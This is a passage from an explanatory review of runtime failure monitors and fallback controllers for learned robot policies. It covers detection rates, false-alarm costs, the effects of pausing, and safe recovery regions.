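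*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks for two kinds of failure. The first is erratic behaviour. The policies it monitors plan several actions ahead, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel adds up the differences between these overlapping plans and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The second is a lack of progress, which a vision-language model checks for in video of the robot. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of the 10 successful runs. In a simulated box-closing task, it caught every erratic failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

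Sentinel took an average of 9.6 seconds to raise an alarm in the real runs. That may be soon enough for a badly placed chair but not for a robot that is falling over. Sentinel also has no guaranteed detection rate, and its erratic-behaviour check has a guaranteed limit on false alarms only in conditions like those of the successful runs used to set the threshold.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many unnecessary stops if failures are rare. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested a failure detector on 2,772 runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. At one threshold, the detector caught 80% of failures and flagged 2.0% of successful runs, so about a third of its alarms were false. At a more sensitive threshold, it caught 96% of failures but flagged 6.1% of successful runs, so more than half of its alarms were false.

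Whether a monitor is worthwhile depends on the cost of a stop. Suppose it catches a share $d$ of failures and stops a share $f$ of runs that would have succeeded. If each stop costs $k$, the monitor pays for itself when

$$(1-s)\,d\,(c-k) > s f\,(g+k).$$

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures but also stops 10% of good runs, and each success scores 1 point while each stop loses 1 point. If the controller succeeds in 98% of runs, adding the monitor raises the average score only when a failure loses more than about 12 points. If perturbations lower the success rate to 70%, the monitor helps when a failure loses more than about 1.5 points.

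The response to an alarm must also help. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that predicting failure isn't enough, and evaluates monitors by whether acting on their alarms improves the outcome. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after a runtime perturbation raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four policies but lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five policies.

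The gains from pausing may be misleading. When the target moved, a pause raised FastWAM's success from 21% to 93%. Yet when the target started in a different place, FastWAM succeeded in only about 37% of episodes. A pause shouldn't make a policy better at finding a moved object, so it may have made the test easier in some other way, perhaps by undoing or preventing the move.

A fallback must also work despite the fault that triggered it. If a camera fails, a second controller that relies on the same camera loses the same input. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component can share its design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead.

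With these additions, engineers must build and test three components and determine which states the emergency controller can recover from. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the region formed by these states limits how freely the capable controller can act. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the monitor must intervene early and the capable controller loses much of its advantage. They enlarge the region by switching between several emergency controllers, which adds more parts to verify. In their tests, the system kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults.

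A corrective layer, like the one Jayasinghe and colleagues tested, avoids a complete handover by adjusting the main controller's commands. But limiting the size of each correction does not limit how the robot moves, and the researchers give no formal guarantee of stability. A company that adds such a layer would therefore need to repeat its fault tests on the complete system.
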